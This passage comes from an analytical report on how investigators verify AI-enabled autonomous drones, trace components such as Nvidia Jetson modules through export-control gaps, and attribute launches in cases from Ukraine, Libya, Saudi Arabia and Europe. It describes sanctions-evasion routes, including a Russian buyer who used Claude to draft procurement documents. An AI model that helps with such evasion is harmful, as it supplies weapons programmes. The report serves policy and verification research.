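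The V2U's behaviour in flight provided some further evidence. In May 2025, Beskrestnov described seven of the drones circling above the village of Velykyi Burluk before reportedly diving at cars and people in its market. He said that one had coloured markings on its wings so that the drones could recognise one another. Flying seven drones together in a circle is harder for seven separate pilots than for software. But coordinated flight is a form of navigation, and a person using the mobile link could still have chosen the market as the target.

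In June 2025, Ukrainian forces shot down a new version of the Shahed-136 with the serial number MS001. It contained an infrared camera and a Jetson Orin module, which could compare the camera's images with stored models "for targeting or selecting targets in automatic mode", according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone with AI* (2025). As in the UN's account of Libya, the "or" matters because the description covers both an aiming aid and an autonomous weapon. Militarnyi's *Russia Receives Upgraded Shahed-136 Drone With Thermal Guidance* pointed out that the same function could support reconnaissance.

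Photographs of a Shahed with a thermal camera, which came down that month, also showed a communication antenna near the camera. Militarnyi, in *Russia Uses New Shahed With Thermal Imaging in Ukraine*, took this as a sign that a ground station could control the drone in flight. Major General Vladyslav Klochkov of Ukraine nevertheless wrote on LinkedIn that the MS001 could see, analyse, decide and strike without external commands, TechSpot reported. He may have known more than he wrote, but he also credited the drone with real-time telemetry, meaning it sent data back during flight, so it was not cut off from its operators as the Molniyas were.

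Defence Intelligence of Ukraine was more careful about the S-71M Monochrome, a new air-launched cruise missile. In its *War&Sanctions* (2026) announcement of 12 August, it reported a Jetson Orin in the missile and said only that this "may indicate" the use of AI. The missile's designers might have wanted the module to navigate without satellite signals, recognise a building that a planner had chosen, or pick a target from several. Levytska (2026) kept the cautious wording in *Ukrainian intelligence identifies AI module in new Russian missile*. The announcement listed 35 electronic components, but these came from several weapons. They included a Chinese camera from a jet-powered Shahed variant and parts of the seeker in a Kinzhal ballistic missile, so the length of the list is not further evidence that the S-71M uses AI.

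### How much a module proves

Finding an AI module in a drone should raise an investigator's estimate that the drone is autonomous, but by how much depends on how common modules are in drones that are not autonomous. Suppose, using figures invented for illustration, that an investigator has 1,000 recovered drones and initially believes that 20% of them are autonomous. Of the autonomous drones, 95% carry an AI module, as do 60% of the others, which use it for navigation, terminal guidance or reconnaissance.

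| | Autonomous | Not autonomous | Share that is autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module found | 190 | 480 | 28% |
| No module found | 10 | 320 | 3% |
| All drones | 200 | 800 | 20% |

Finding a module raises the estimated probability that a drone was autonomous only from 20% to about 28%, because modules are only about 1.6 times as common in autonomous drones as in the rest. Finding no module appears far more informative, since it lowers the estimate to about 3%.

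This second result agrees with Kallenborn, who writes that the absence of an AI chip would be strong evidence that a system lacks autonomous capabilities. But the result depends heavily on the 95% figure, which his own paintball turrets give reason to doubt. Some weapons select targets without anything like a Jetson. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine reports that Russia has begun to fit Geran-2 drones with a passive radar seeker, which detects the emissions of air defence radars so that the drone can attack them. Homing on a radio signal does not require trained image-recognition software. If such a drone flew to an area and dived at whichever radar was switched on, it would be an autonomous weapon that needed no AI module.

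If only half of the autonomous drones carried a module, the drones without one would include 100 that were autonomous and 320 that were not, so about 24% would be autonomous. Finding no module would then make autonomy slightly more likely than before. If the proportion were 60%, the same as among the other drones, neither finding a module nor failing to find one would change the probability of autonomy. A missing module is therefore much better evidence that a drone did not recognise targets by sight than that it did not select its own targets. This is a smaller problem for somebody alleging an undeclared AI weapon, because a radar-homing drone without AI would fall outside the accusation. It matters more to an inspector enforcing a ban on autonomous weapons, because the ban would cover such a drone.

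Investigators usually have more than one clue. If a drone with the module also has no antenna, and 80% of autonomous drones lack an antenna but only 20% of others do, the estimated probability that it is autonomous rises from 28% to about 61%. However, this calculation treats the two clues as independent, and they probably aren't. A drone that uses its camera to follow terrain to fixed coordinates would carry a module and might well have no antenna. If half of the non-autonomous drones with modules lacked antennas, the estimate would reach only 39%. Adding up suspicious features is risky when one less alarming explanation accounts for several of them, which is why the Zaporizhzhia investigators needed the code.

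### The limits of checking after use

Besides wreckage, Kallenborn suggests using sensors, which might reveal a weapon that reacts faster than any person could. A swarm of hundreds of drones is unlikely to have a pilot for each, though he concedes that drones following a programmed route by satellite navigation would look much the same. Drones that changed their behaviour in response to events would be stronger evidence of autonomy. Intercepted orders, government policies and military training could also help show whether an allegation was plausible. He thinks such checks might discourage the worst uses of autonomous weapons and encourage norms of responsible use, though he does not expect them to stop every use.

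He also writes that forensics is unlikely to be a "verification panacea". Sophisticated military drones may destroy themselves or use encryption to keep investigators out. Examiners may be able to compare a recovered commercial drone with a reference copy of its standard hardware and software, but they have no such copy for a military drone. *Drone Forensics*, from JAPCC, a NATO-linked centre for air power, predicts similar trouble with home-built and heavily modified drones, which 3D printing and a worldwide supply of parts have made easier to produce.

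In the Zaporizhzhia case, investigators could read the software because the module was unencrypted and, by Kramer's account, belonged to an experimental system. An army may protect its drones better once they are in regular service, so the same method may then fail. Investigators also recover a biased sample, because the intact drones are the ones that failed, while the attacks that raise the gravest questions tend to be those in which the warhead worked.

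Kallenborn wants governments and campaign groups to fund research into whether examiners can tell that a weapon is able to operate autonomously. Better techniques would be less useful for establishing whether the operators had used an autonomous mode, unless the drone had kept a record.

Better techniques would not change who reaches the wreckage first either. A drone that has crossed the front usually comes down among the people it was attacking, so the investigators often belong to a warring side, and outsiders depend on them for access. In Zaporizhzhia, this gave Ukraine control of the evidence against Russia. Any fragments of the ten Ukrainian quadcopters from the test near Bakhmut presumably fell among Russian troops, so Russia would decide whether anyone else could examine them.

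## Tracing parts to a buyer, and the reach of export controls

When investigators cannot read a drone's software, they can usually still read the numbers on its parts. Tracing those numbers may identify a buyer, which helps establish the weapon's origin. It may also provide evidence of what the buyer knew, since someone who lies about why he wants a component probably has a use for it that he wants to hide.

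### From a part number to a purchaser

A trace starts with the marking on the part, which identifies the manufacturer and often the batch. The manufacturer looks up which distributor received that batch, the distributor looks up its customer, and so on through any resellers to the end user, in this case the factory that fitted the part into a weapon. The trace succeeds only if every company in the chain kept records, agrees to share them and sold to somebody who gave a true name.

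Reading the markings takes time. Investigators need a microscope to see the model and batch numbers on the transistors in Russia's Geran drones, according to *Ukraine war*, a report for the German broadcaster DW (Oshuev and Berdnyk, 2026). There are also many parts to trace. By the summer of 2022, Conflict Armament Research, whose field teams document weapons in war zones, had identified more than 650 models of foreign component from 144 manufacturers in Russian equipment. Hunterbrook's *How Western Tech Powers Russia’s War Against Ukrainian Civilians* cites an investigation that found 891 foreign components from 138 companies in a single type of fighter, the Su-35S.

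Ukraine's military intelligence service lists components found in Russian weapons in an online database called War & Sanctions. By 13 November 2026 it held 6,377 records, nine of which named Nvidia as the manufacturer, according to the American lawyer Jackson (2026) in *Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles*. He warns that nine is the number of records, not weapons. A record might represent one missile or a thousand drones, so the database is a good guide to which parts Russia uses but not to how many.

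Mistakes at the start of a trace lead investigators to the wrong company. The V2U drone relied heavily on foreign parts, most of them Chinese, yet Defence Blog's *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone* quotes the intelligence service as saying it had Russian labelling. Bosch told DW that a fuel pump listed under its name was not its product and might be a counterfeit. News reports also contain errors. OODA Loop's *Ukraine says Nvidia Jetson gear found in Russian S-71M missile* wrongly attributed all 35 components that Ukraine announced in August 2026 to the S-71M. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Responds After AI Chip Found Inside Russian Stealth Missile* wrongly linked the missile's vision system to the Chinese camera from the jet-powered Shahed. An investigator who relied on either article would ask the camera's maker about the wrong weapon.

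### Where the Jetson trail stops

Most of the Nvidia modules in Russian weapons cannot be traced past the manufacturer using public information. *Shahed-136 (GERAN-2) MS001* (2025), the entry for the upgraded Shahed in the Ukrainian database War & Sanctions, gives the product, its maker and the country where the maker is headquartered. It also includes a request for information on how the part reached Russia. The product is a Jetson Orin Nano Developer Kit, the boxed version that hobbyists and students buy. This hints at a retail purchase, in which case the seller might have had no reason to ask for more than a delivery address.

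The manufacturing date is often the most useful thing on a part, because it rules out older shipments. Rheinmetall told DW that German customs had alerted it in January 2024 to civilian fuel pumps, made in July 2020, that had reached Russia. Those pumps could have arrived legally before the full-scale invasion of 2022. The S-71M's module, an Nvidia Orin NX, must have arrived later, since according to OODA Loop, Nvidia released that model in 2023, a year after closing its Russian offices.

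Reports differ on when the factory made this module. HotHardware uses the serial markings to date the processor's packaging to October 2025. Dovhaniuk, in *A microcomputer was discovered in the new Russian Monochrome missile*, takes a manufacturing date of March 2025 from the Ukrainian portal. On either date, Russia obtained the module more than three years after Nvidia stopped selling there.

Dovhaniuk also gives the United States as the country of manufacture, but this may be a misreading of the database, whose Shahed entry lists the country of the maker's headquarters. The actual place of manufacture would reveal little about where a board was first sold. In the Nvidia developer forum thread *Jetson Orin Nano 8GB Country of Origin*, a customer pointed out that the company's documents give the origin of one Orin module as "China or USA", so a board stamped "Made in China" may have been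 sold first in Shenzhen, Munich or Texas.

Nvidia pointed to resellers, as it had over the Zaporizhzhia drones, this time to resellers of used modules. It described the Jetson Orin as a consumer-grade product for students, developers and startups. "We cannot track products after they are sold," a spokesperson said in a statement that HotHardware printed in full. The company said it would act if it found a customer breaking American export controls.

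Resale is hard to trace, and nobody has published evidence that Nvidia knowingly supplied a Russian weapons maker. But the second-hand market is a weak explanation for the S-71M. Ukraine announced the find on 12 August 2026, about 17 months at most after the module was made, or ten if HotHardware's date is right. That leaves little time for a previous owner, and a new module from a distributor fits the dates at least as well. Most things that end up in improvised weapons were also "not designed for military purposes". YAC News' *Nvidia chips and Israeli technology reach Russian weapons via China* (2026) notes that Nvidia's developer blog recommends the same model for drones. Most drones are civilian, so this is not an admission, but it does mean that Nvidia expected drone builders among its customers.

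Investigators can also start from imports into Russia. Reuters used customs data from C4ADS, an American non-profit that studies illicit trade, to report that about $17.6 million of Nvidia goods entered Russia through Hong Kong consignors between August and December 2023. Jackson, who summarises the report, says that the consignments included the Jetson TX2, the model Ukraine had found in the Lancet. But the figure covers all kinds of Nvidia products, and a customs entry for a box of modules does not show which module ended up in which drone.

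A few traces reach a named buyer. *Chessmen are being assembled*, from the Ukrainian news agency UNN, relays media reports that a Russian company called IDS bought Nvidia products through an intermediary in Uzbekistan. In its published findings on the V2U, Ukraine identified two Russian and two Chinese companies involved in supplying and assembling the drone's components. Jackson calls such a designation a lead, which seems right, since no court has tested the evidence behind it. *Ukrainian Intelligence Uncovers Use of Western Tech in Russian Attack UAV*, from iHLS, prices the V2U's Nvidia module at $249. Nvidia's sales records might not help trace that module, because it came inside the drone's Chinese minicomputer. Nvidia may have sold it to a Chinese electronics firm with an ordinary business, which then sold to a dealer, leaving the military buyer several sales away.

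### German transistors

The parts in the Geran drones pose the same problem on a larger scale. The Ukrainian database lists 137 German components, more than half of them from drones. Ukraine's intelligence service told DW that the control system of each Geran, from the Geran-2 onwards, uses eight to 12 German transistors. Russia was aiming to build 40,000 Geran-2s a year, so it would need 320,000 to 480,000 of these transistors annually.

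Nobody has established how the parts reach Russia. The intelligence service assumes that Russia orders most of them inside Germany, through dummy companies. Viktor Winkler, a German sanctions lawyer, also suspects that criminal firms buy from manufacturers and ship straight to Russia, and says that deliveries through third countries have declined since 2022. Bosch, by contrast, speaks of parallel imports from countries that have not joined the sanctions. Würth Elektronik could not rule out that the parts were stock left over from before the war. TDK Electronics said Russians may be importing washing machines and cars and taking them apart.

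The dispute matters because each route calls for a different response. German police can raid a dummy company in Germany, and pressure on governments in Central Asia or the Gulf might close a third-country route, but neither would stop transistors that arrive inside washing machines. The manufacturers benefit from explanations that place the fault furthest from themselves, and Ukraine benefits from those that would make Germany act, so their opinions are weak evidence without shipping records.

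Infineon, which makes many of the transistors, produces around 30 billion chips a year. It says it stops supplying a business partner when it receives concrete evidence of trade with Russia. A part that small and common may be traceable only as far as its first distributor.

### What the law controls

The US Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department enforces, cover American products wherever they are and some foreign products made with American technology. A trader in Hong Kong who forwards a Jetson to Moscow can therefore break American law without having dealt with an American. But he is much harder to punish, because China does not apply the Western sanctions.

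How strictly the rules treat a product depends on its classification code. Replies in two threads on Nvidia's developer forum, *Jetson Nano Export Controls* and *Jetson ECCN codes*, gave the Jetson Nano kit and an industrial version of the larger Xavier module the code 5A992.c, which covers mass-market products that contain encryption. Nvidia's *DRIVE AGX Thor Regulatory Compliance and Safety Guide* (2025) gives a related computer for cars the code 4A994.L, which covers computers built around moderately fast chips. Both codes are in the most lightly controlled part of the American list, and goods under them can go to most countries without a licence. Nvidia also lists its products' codes in *Export Regulations*, but for information only, so exporters cannot treat them as a guarantee.

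The stricter treatment that Washington gives to data-centre chips does not reach these modules. The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) sets out a measure called total processing performance, which is roughly a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. HotHardware puts the Orin NX at up to 157 trillion operations per second. At eight bits each, the score is

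157 × 8 = 1,256,

and the lowest score at which the 2023 rule could apply its advanced-chip controls was 1,600. A computer can thus be too slow to worry the officials who drafted that rule and still be fast enough to recognise a propane tank.

For Russia, the classification makes much less difference. Since 2022 the United States has required a licence for nearly all electronics going there, and its policy is to refuse most applications. The EU has its own prohibitions, in a regulation it has amended repeatedly. In February 2024, for example, it added 27 names to its list of those directly supporting Russia's military industry, who face tighter limits on dual-use goods. The United States, the EU, Britain and Japan also share a Common High Priority List of 50 customs codes for goods that Russia wants for its weapons. Integrated circuits have top priority on the list, which also includes many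 transistors and the customs code Nvidia uses for its Thor kit.

Because the list uses customs codes, a border officer or a bank clerk can apply it without engineering training. But the codes are broad, and the one for the Thor kit also covers the processing unit of an ordinary desktop computer. A sudden rise in such imports by a small country next to Russia deserves an inquiry, although the cause could be schools buying computers.

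The legal gap lies in sales to third countries. In the United States, an exporter who sends a Jetson straight to Russia without a licence can face a civil penalty even if he misunderstood the rules. If he sends it to Turkey or Hong Kong instead, he has usually broken no law unless he knew where it was going next. Some governments cover such sales with end-use rules, which can require a licence for an otherwise uncontrolled product if the seller knows that it is for a forbidden military purpose. YAC News reports that Israel has no such rule for dual-use exports, and that at least 30 shipments of Israeli-made chip manufacturing equipment reached Russia in the 17 months after the invasion.

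### What a supplier has to know

American export regulations define "knowledge" broadly. It includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it when a seller consciously disregards facts or deliberately avoids learning them. The Commerce Department publishes lists of warning signs, such as a customer's reluctance to say what a product is for. EU law forbids knowingly and intentionally taking part in evading sanctions, and since 2024 this has included a person who realises that a deal may have that effect and accepts the risk. The EU also requires exporters of certain sensitive goods to include a ban on re-export to Russia in their contracts with buyers in most non-EU countries.

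A distributor who sold a crate of edge modules to a trading firm is probably safe if the firm has a website, a warehouse and a plausible story about factory cameras. He is in trouble if the firm opened last month, ordered far more than it could use and asked him to leave its name off the invoice. Nvidia is further removed from the buyer. Its managers must know that some Jetsons reach Russian weapons, because so many have been found there, but prosecutors would have to show what they knew about a particular sale. General awareness that a fraction of a popular product is diverted would be a weak basis for a criminal case against almost any manufacturer.

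The end-use statement is supposed to give the seller the information he needs, but it is weak because the buyer writes it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives a rare view of this from the buyer's side. It describes operations shut down by the company, which makes the Claude models. In one, labelled GTG-27006, a self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to research suppliers and draft documents for dual-use goods. Anthropic judged that the likely customers were the Russian government and its defence industry.

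The buyer wanted German-made magnetometers, which measure magnetic fields, and approached a distributor in China, claiming that his customer needed them for civilian biomedical work. The purchasing emails described him as representing an unnamed research organisation. Meanwhile, he had Claude write briefings in Russian to his director that cited the European controls, acknowledged that they blocked direct supply and described the plan as a way round them.

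Supply-chain investigators almost never obtain evidence like the briefings, which show what the buyer knew, in its own words. A seller would have seen only the emails. The German manufacturer, if the order reached it, might have seen only a routine purchase by a Chinese distributor. The emails asked for delivery to Russia, so the distributor had a warning sign that the manufacturer lacked, but European law has little power over a Chinese company.

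Anthropic does not report whether the distributor believed the story or delivered anything, and it could not confirm the final customer for some orders. The goods included solar wafers, oxygen systems for aircrew and encryption equipment, but no AI modules. The same person was arranging to build a hospital for a unit of Russia's National Guard. The case shows how a military buyer can pose as a civilian, but not how any Jetson reached Russia. Anthropic says such work was hard to catch because each request, for a quotation or a list of suppliers, looked ordinary by itself.

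### Cost and delay

Supporters of export controls argue that even if Russia can still get the parts, smuggling takes time and money, smuggled goods are less reliable, and every intermediary takes a share. Russia appears to be using different parts than before. A Ukrainian intelligence official told DW that up to 80% of the components in some types of Shahed were American in 2023, whereas up to 60% now come from China. He also said that Russian manufacturers consider the Chinese alternatives to German transistors inferior, so a forced switch would reduce quality somewhat.

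Those percentages are maximums for particular models, not averages, so they measure a trend poorly. They also depend on how the investigators classify parts, since the V2U's Chinese minicomputer contains an American module and could be counted as Chinese or American. Export controls are only one possible reason for the shift. Chinese electronics are cheap, and a Russian factory might have switched to them for that reason alone.

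The prices of these parts give little support to the case for export controls. DW found the German transistors on eBay at about $29.90 for five, or roughly $72 for twelve. If smugglers charged ten times as much, the twelve would cost about $720, for a drone that most estimates price in the tens of thousands of dollars. The same markup on a $249 Jetson would add more than $2,000, which would matter little to a missile programme but might make a light, cheap drone like the Molniya uneconomical. Higher prices therefore seem most likely to hinder the cheap AI drones that an army hopes to build in large numbers.

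Quantity seems to be less of an obstacle. To put a $249 module in each of 40,000 drones a year, Russia would need just under $10 million of modules at the retail price. Reuters reported that $17.6 million of Nvidia goods arrived through Hong Kong in five months. Most of that may have been graphics cards, and the routes have probably changed since 2023, but it suggests that smugglers could handle the volume. An experimental programme such as the one at Zaporizhzhia needs far fewer modules, and a few dozen would fit in a suitcase, so the controls are weakest while a weapon is still being tested.

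The S-71M gives a rough limit on how long the controls delayed one module. If the module took at most 17 months to go from the factory through the intermediaries into a finished missile and then to the ground, the controls cannot have delayed it for longer than that. Other modules may have taken much longer or never arrived. The evidence also lacks the comparison needed to measure what the controls achieve. A researcher would need to know what Russia paid for the same modules before 2022, how many it tried to buy afterwards and how many orders failed. Failed orders leave no wreckage, so a study based on recovered weapons will always make the controls look less effective than they are.

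Enforcement has also been uneven, which makes it harder to tell whether the rules are weak or neglected. In January 2025 the U.S. State Department announced sanctions meant to disrupt evasion networks and supplies to Russia's military industry. YAC News, a small outlet whose article is openly hostile to the Trump administration, reports that the new administration then took no new sanctions or export-control action against Russia for at least six months of 2025. It also reports that the Commerce Department has added no company to its Entity List, the blacklist of foreign buyers, since 9 October of that year. If this is right, front companies opened after that date have had no reason to fear being listed. Buyers can also register new companies much faster than the government can investigate existing ones. American courts have convicted some individuals, including two Israelis found guilty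 since 2022 of supplying Russian buyers.

Congress has shown more interest. In August 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren called on Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to testify about how the company monitors where its products go (IANS, *US Senator calls for Congressional action over reports of Nvidia chips*, 2026). Huang appeared before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. He acknowledged that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, and maintained that the company had complied with export controls (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026).

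### Closer control of the modules

EconoTimes' *U.S. Weighs New Export Controls on Nvidia’s Jetson Robotics Chips* (2026) reported on 30 November that American officials were considering tighter export controls on Nvidia's Jetson family but had not decided which models, if any, to include. Companies that build robots around a Jetson would have to revise their software, re-optimise their AI models and repeat their tests if they lost access to it, and the Chinese alternatives may be slower.

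A Russian weapons designer would face the same work, but only once and for a drone that his government wants badly, whereas thousands of small firms would each have to do it for a warehouse robot or a crop scanner. A worldwide licence requirement would therefore fall mostly on people who have nothing to do with the war, and it would give Chinese chipmakers a reason to improve their products. The requirement would make more sense if Russia had no substitute for the Jetson, or if officials could limit it to the few countries through which most of the smuggled modules pass. They would need better shipping data to identify those countries.

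Checks by distributors would be less disruptive. A distributor can ask who the end user is before it fills a large order, refuse new firms that cannot explain themselves, and report refusals so that the buyer does not simply order from another distributor. Infineon and Würth describe policies like these. But TDK admits that it cannot fully trace small orders from development laboratories and private individuals, and Nvidia says it makes the Jetson for those customers. Such checks would probably work better against a buyer supplying a production line than against a workshop that wants ten modules for a trial.

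Nvidia has begun to track its most expensive products. On 30 November it said that it would require cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool, which lets customers verify where their chips are. Nvidia says the tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre processors. Data centres stay in one place and have network connections, but edge modules are designed to work without a connection, so a module in a drone on its way to a target would have nothing to report its location to.

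A register of serial numbers would suit the modules better. Nvidia or its distributors would record the first buyer of each module, and an investigator who recovered one could ask them for the buyer's name. This would require little new technology, and modules often survive in readable condition, as the ones from Zaporizhzhia did. It would not work for transistors, which carry batch numbers and sell by the billion. The register would not record resales, but the investigator would have one real company to question, and a company whose modules turned up in three different weapons would struggle to explain that as chance.

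The register would also become a target for spies. Anthropic reports that a hacking group it links to Russian state espionage broke into the email of at least two makers of drone components and worked out which suppliers one product depended on. A database of everyone who buys edge modules would be valuable to such a group because it would include the companies that build drones for Ukraine. Nvidia could reduce the risk by keeping the records itself and answering only requests about a particular serial number, but investigators would then depend on the company whose sales they were examining.

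## Establishing who launched a weapon and what they intended

The buyer of a module may never see the weapon it ends up in, so an accuser who has traced the parts still has to find out who launched the weapon. *Russia's UAV Campaign Over Europe* (Edwards, Fox O'Loughlin and Bearn, 2026), a study for the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London think tank, breaks attribution into three questions: whether the hardware came from Russia; who launched it, from where, and on whose immediate orders; and whether the Kremlin was directing a campaign or researchers had linked unrelated acts. The same questions apply to any attack, with the suspected country in place of Russia.

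### The evidence of a launch

Investigators work mainly from debris, flight paths, radio signals, intelligence and claims of responsibility. Debris identifies the type of weapon and often its maker. A weapon's radar track or the side of a building it struck suggests the direction it came from, and its range limits how far away the launch site can be. Intelligence agencies have satellite pictures, intercepted calls and informants, but seldom publish enough for outsiders to check their conclusions. Armed groups sometimes claim attacks they did not carry out.

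A pilot's radio transmissions can place an operator at a particular spot while the drone is in the air, and they show that somebody was flying it. A weapon that needs no radio link, such as the drones over Zaporizhzhia, gives investigators no such signal. They can still use other sources, including the people around the launch, who have to drive to a site, take orders and report back.

Investigators have already faced weapons that need no pilot, such as cruise missiles that follow a programmed route. Software that chooses targets adds a different problem, because it makes the place a weapon hits weaker evidence of what the attacker intended. When a missile flies to set coordinates, the place it hits is good evidence of where somebody aimed it, but a drone with this software may have turned towards something it recognised.

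### A rare missile in Libya

On 20 April 2019, during Khalifa Haftar's offensive, an air strike hit the approaches to Al Aziziya, near Tripoli. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya identified the weapon from photographs of its remains as a Blue Arrow 7, a Chinese air-to-surface missile new to Libya. Shephard Media's *Libya air strikes point to possible UAE involvement, says UN report*, which describes the Panel's confidential interim report of 2 May, states that only China, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) used the missile. The Panel was investigating the "probable use" of Chinese Wing Loong drones by Haftar's army "or by a third party" supporting it. Middle East Eye kept the Panel's caution in its headline, *UN finds likely use of armed drone in Libya*, unlike headlines about the Panel's later statements on the Kargu-2.

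By December 2019 the Panel had a stronger case. The missile was "ballistically paired" with the Wing Loong II, meaning that engineers had adapted the drone's software and sights to the missile and tested the two together. No other aircraft the Panel had identified in Libya could fire it. One of the drones had crashed in August, with five of the missiles lying beside the wreck, and satellite pictures showed others at an air base. The Panel established that neither the manufacturer nor China had supplied the drones directly to Libya, and found that the UAE had broken the arms embargo by transferring them.

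Identifying the supplier did not establish who flew the drones. The Panel thought Haftar's units were not capable of operating them, and noted that the ranks of six Emirati servicemen killed at the base in September would not be unusual for a drone team. Yet its table of unlawful strikes lists a Wing Loong attack that killed 42 people in Murzuq as under the "direction and operational control" of Haftar's forces. The UAE may have supplied the drone and its crew while Haftar's officers chose the target.

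Journalists extended the method to single attacks. A missile killed 26 unarmed cadets at a Tripoli military academy on 4 January 2020, and Haftar's side suggested that a local mortar shell might have killed them. BBC's *UAE implicated in lethal drone strike in Libya* (2020) matched the shrapnel to a Blue Arrow 7 missile and found that Wing Loong II drones were then flying from only one Libyan base, where the UAE supplied and operated them. An arms registry recorded that the UAE had bought 15 Wing Loongs and 350 of the missiles in 2017. The UAE, which had previously denied military involvement in Libya, did not comment.

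This reasoning requires that only one model of aircraft could have fired the missile, and that it had only one base and one owner. It suits a large, expensive drone that few states possess. Even then, investigators have to repeat it for each date, because the Panel's satellite pictures had shown Wing Loongs at a different base a few months earlier. It would hardly work for a Molniya built from parts on general sale.

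### The attack on Saudi oil

On 14 September 2019, drones and cruise missiles hit the oil plant at Abqaiq and the Khurais oilfield, temporarily halting about half of Saudi Arabia's oil production. The Houthis, the Yemeni movement that a Saudi-led coalition had been bombing since 2015, claimed to have carried out the attack with ten drones. Four days later the Saudi military displayed debris that did not match the Houthis' claim, from what it counted as 18 drones and seven cruise missiles.

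The weapons had also arrived from the north, while Yemen lies to the south. Direction alone proved little, because a weapon that follows a programmed route can circle round before it strikes. Range was stronger evidence. The UN panel that monitored sanctions on Yemen concluded in January 2020 that the Houthis had not launched the attack, partly because the weapons probably lacked the range to reach the target from Houthi-held territory.

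The United States and Saudi Arabia blamed Iran, which denied involvement. Britain, France and Germany joined them on 23 September, saying there was "no other plausible explanation". In December, UN officials still could not confirm that the weapons were Iranian. In June 2020 they concluded that the cruise missiles were at least partly of Iranian origin. American officials said that the launch site was in Iran but published no evidence proving it.

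Investigators got this far without a pilot's radio signal. They had plenty of debris, a fixed target that the attacker had clearly chosen, and a short list of states able to make such weapons. The case is also a reason to distrust claims of responsibility, since the Houthis had a motive to take the credit and Iran may have been glad to let them.

### Drones over European airports

Nobody doubted that weapons had struck in Libya and Saudi Arabia, but investigators in Denmark could not establish that the airport sightings were drones.

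Copenhagen Airport stopped flights for about four hours on 22 September 2025. Police said they had seen two or three large drones, DW reported, and an officer quoted in Daily Sabah's *Danish police probe drone incident that shut Copenhagen Airport* described the pilot as someone out "to show off and maybe to practice". Oslo's airport also closed after patrols saw "luminous objects moving in the sky", according to EBU's *Drone sightings close Copenhagen and Oslo airports*. Denmark's prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, called the Copenhagen incident the most serious attack on the country's critical infrastructure to date but did not name a culprit, and Russia denied involvement.

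Copenhagen police closed their investigation of the airport shutdown on 25 June 2026 with no suspects. After nine months, they could neither confirm nor rule out that there had been drones, according to *Danish police find no proof drones caused Copenhagen Airport shutdown* (Jeppesen and Rasmussen, 2026). By then, eight of Denmark's 12 police districts had reached conclusions about their own sightings, and none of the eight could say for certain that illegal drones had flown (B.T.'s *Medie*, 2026). The armed forces were more confident, concluding from soldiers' observations and technical information that drones had flown over Danish military installations several times in September 2025.

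A week after the police closed their case, Edwards and colleagues published an analysis that mapped 144 suspected drone sightings across Europe. They judged it "highly likely" that the Kremlin had run a drone campaign and "likely" that some drones flew from Russian-linked vessels, including the "shadow fleet", ships of uncertain ownership that help Russia to avoid sanctions. Burrows (2026), in *Russia waged a drone campaign in Europe*, described the use of ships as "highly likely" too.

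The argument linking ships to the drones rests largely on the ships having been nearby. Up to 20 drones reportedly flew over the port of Køge in January 2025 as a shadow-fleet tanker passed along the Danish coast. But Edwards and colleagues describe Russian-linked traffic on these coasts as constant, so a ship may well be in the area on nights when nobody sees anything. A fairer test would compare nights with and without sightings. Dronewatch, a specialist news site, objected that some of the ships were more than 100 kilometres away and that nobody had produced an intercepted signal, wreckage or video tying a drone to a vessel. The Insider's *IISS report linking Russia's "shadow fleet" to drones in Europe* relays the objections, including one that a supposed drone over a British air base was an American F-15.

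Dronewatch and the Dutch newspaper Trouw had earlier examined 61 European sightings and found no confirmed hostile or illegal drone in 55 of them. Edwards and colleagues reply that European radar was so poor at tracking small drones that most sightings would go unconfirmed even if they were genuine. This is a fair defence, but it also makes the sightings weak evidence for either side. They also suggest that a high rate of false reports is consistent with a Russian plan to create ambiguity. This is harder to accept, because no number of debunked sightings could count against it.

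Burrows reports that Sweden is the only country to have blamed Moscow directly. In February 2026 its military assessed that a drone jammed near a French aircraft carrier had come from a particular Russian spy ship. Sweden could presumably do so because military sensors were monitoring the area. As of July, no government had publicly linked a shadow-fleet ship to a particular flight.

### When a state answers for the weapon

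Even if investigators identify who launched a weapon, they still have to connect that person to a state under the law. This is simplest for a state's organs, such as its army or intelligence service, because their acts count as the state's acts even when they exceed their orders. If Emirati airmen flew the drones over Tripoli, the UAE would be responsible for the strikes, and showing that a Libyan officer had picked the targets would do little to change that.

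Acts by groups that a state merely supports are harder to attribute to that state. In 1986 the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, ruled on a case Nicaragua had brought over American backing for the contra rebels. The United States had financed, trained, armed and supplied the contras, but the court held that this did not make their crimes American acts. That would have required the United States to have "effective control" of the operations in which the crimes took place.

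The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a looser test in 1999, in the appeal of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb. It found that "overall control" of an organised armed group was enough. The state must fund the group and help to plan or coordinate its military activity, but need not order each operation. In 2007 the International Court of Justice kept its own test for state responsibility, but allowed that the looser one might suit the separate question of whether a war is international.

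This is why the launch site matters so much in the Saudi case. If Iranian forces launched the weapons, Iran is responsible, with no need to prove that it controlled another group. If the Houthis launched weapons that Iran had merely given them, Iran's role would meet neither test of control, although it might breach other rules, such as an arms embargo.

Under the rule on organs, it makes little difference that software chose the target. A state is responsible for a drone its army launches, as it is for a shell that lands in the wrong street. Responsibility is less clear when a state gives a militia drones with targeting software already trained. The Nicaragua case is a partial parallel. The court found that a manual the CIA wrote for the contras encouraged breaches of humanitarian law, but it did not attribute the contras' crimes to the United States. Unlike a fighter, who can ignore a manual,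 a drone can only run its software, so a state that decided what the software would attack arguably controlled more of the operation. The militia, however, chose when and where to launch. No international court has ruled on this question.

An older case suggests how to hold a state responsible without identifying who launched a weapon. In 1946 two British destroyers hit mines in the Corfu Channel, off the Albanian coast. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because nobody could have laid them without Albania knowing, and Albania had failed to warn the ships. The court relied on inference because a state that controls territory also controls the evidence there. The same reasoning might apply to a government that let somebody launch undeclared drones from its soil, if an accuser could show that the government must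 have known.

### Commander, programmer, supplier

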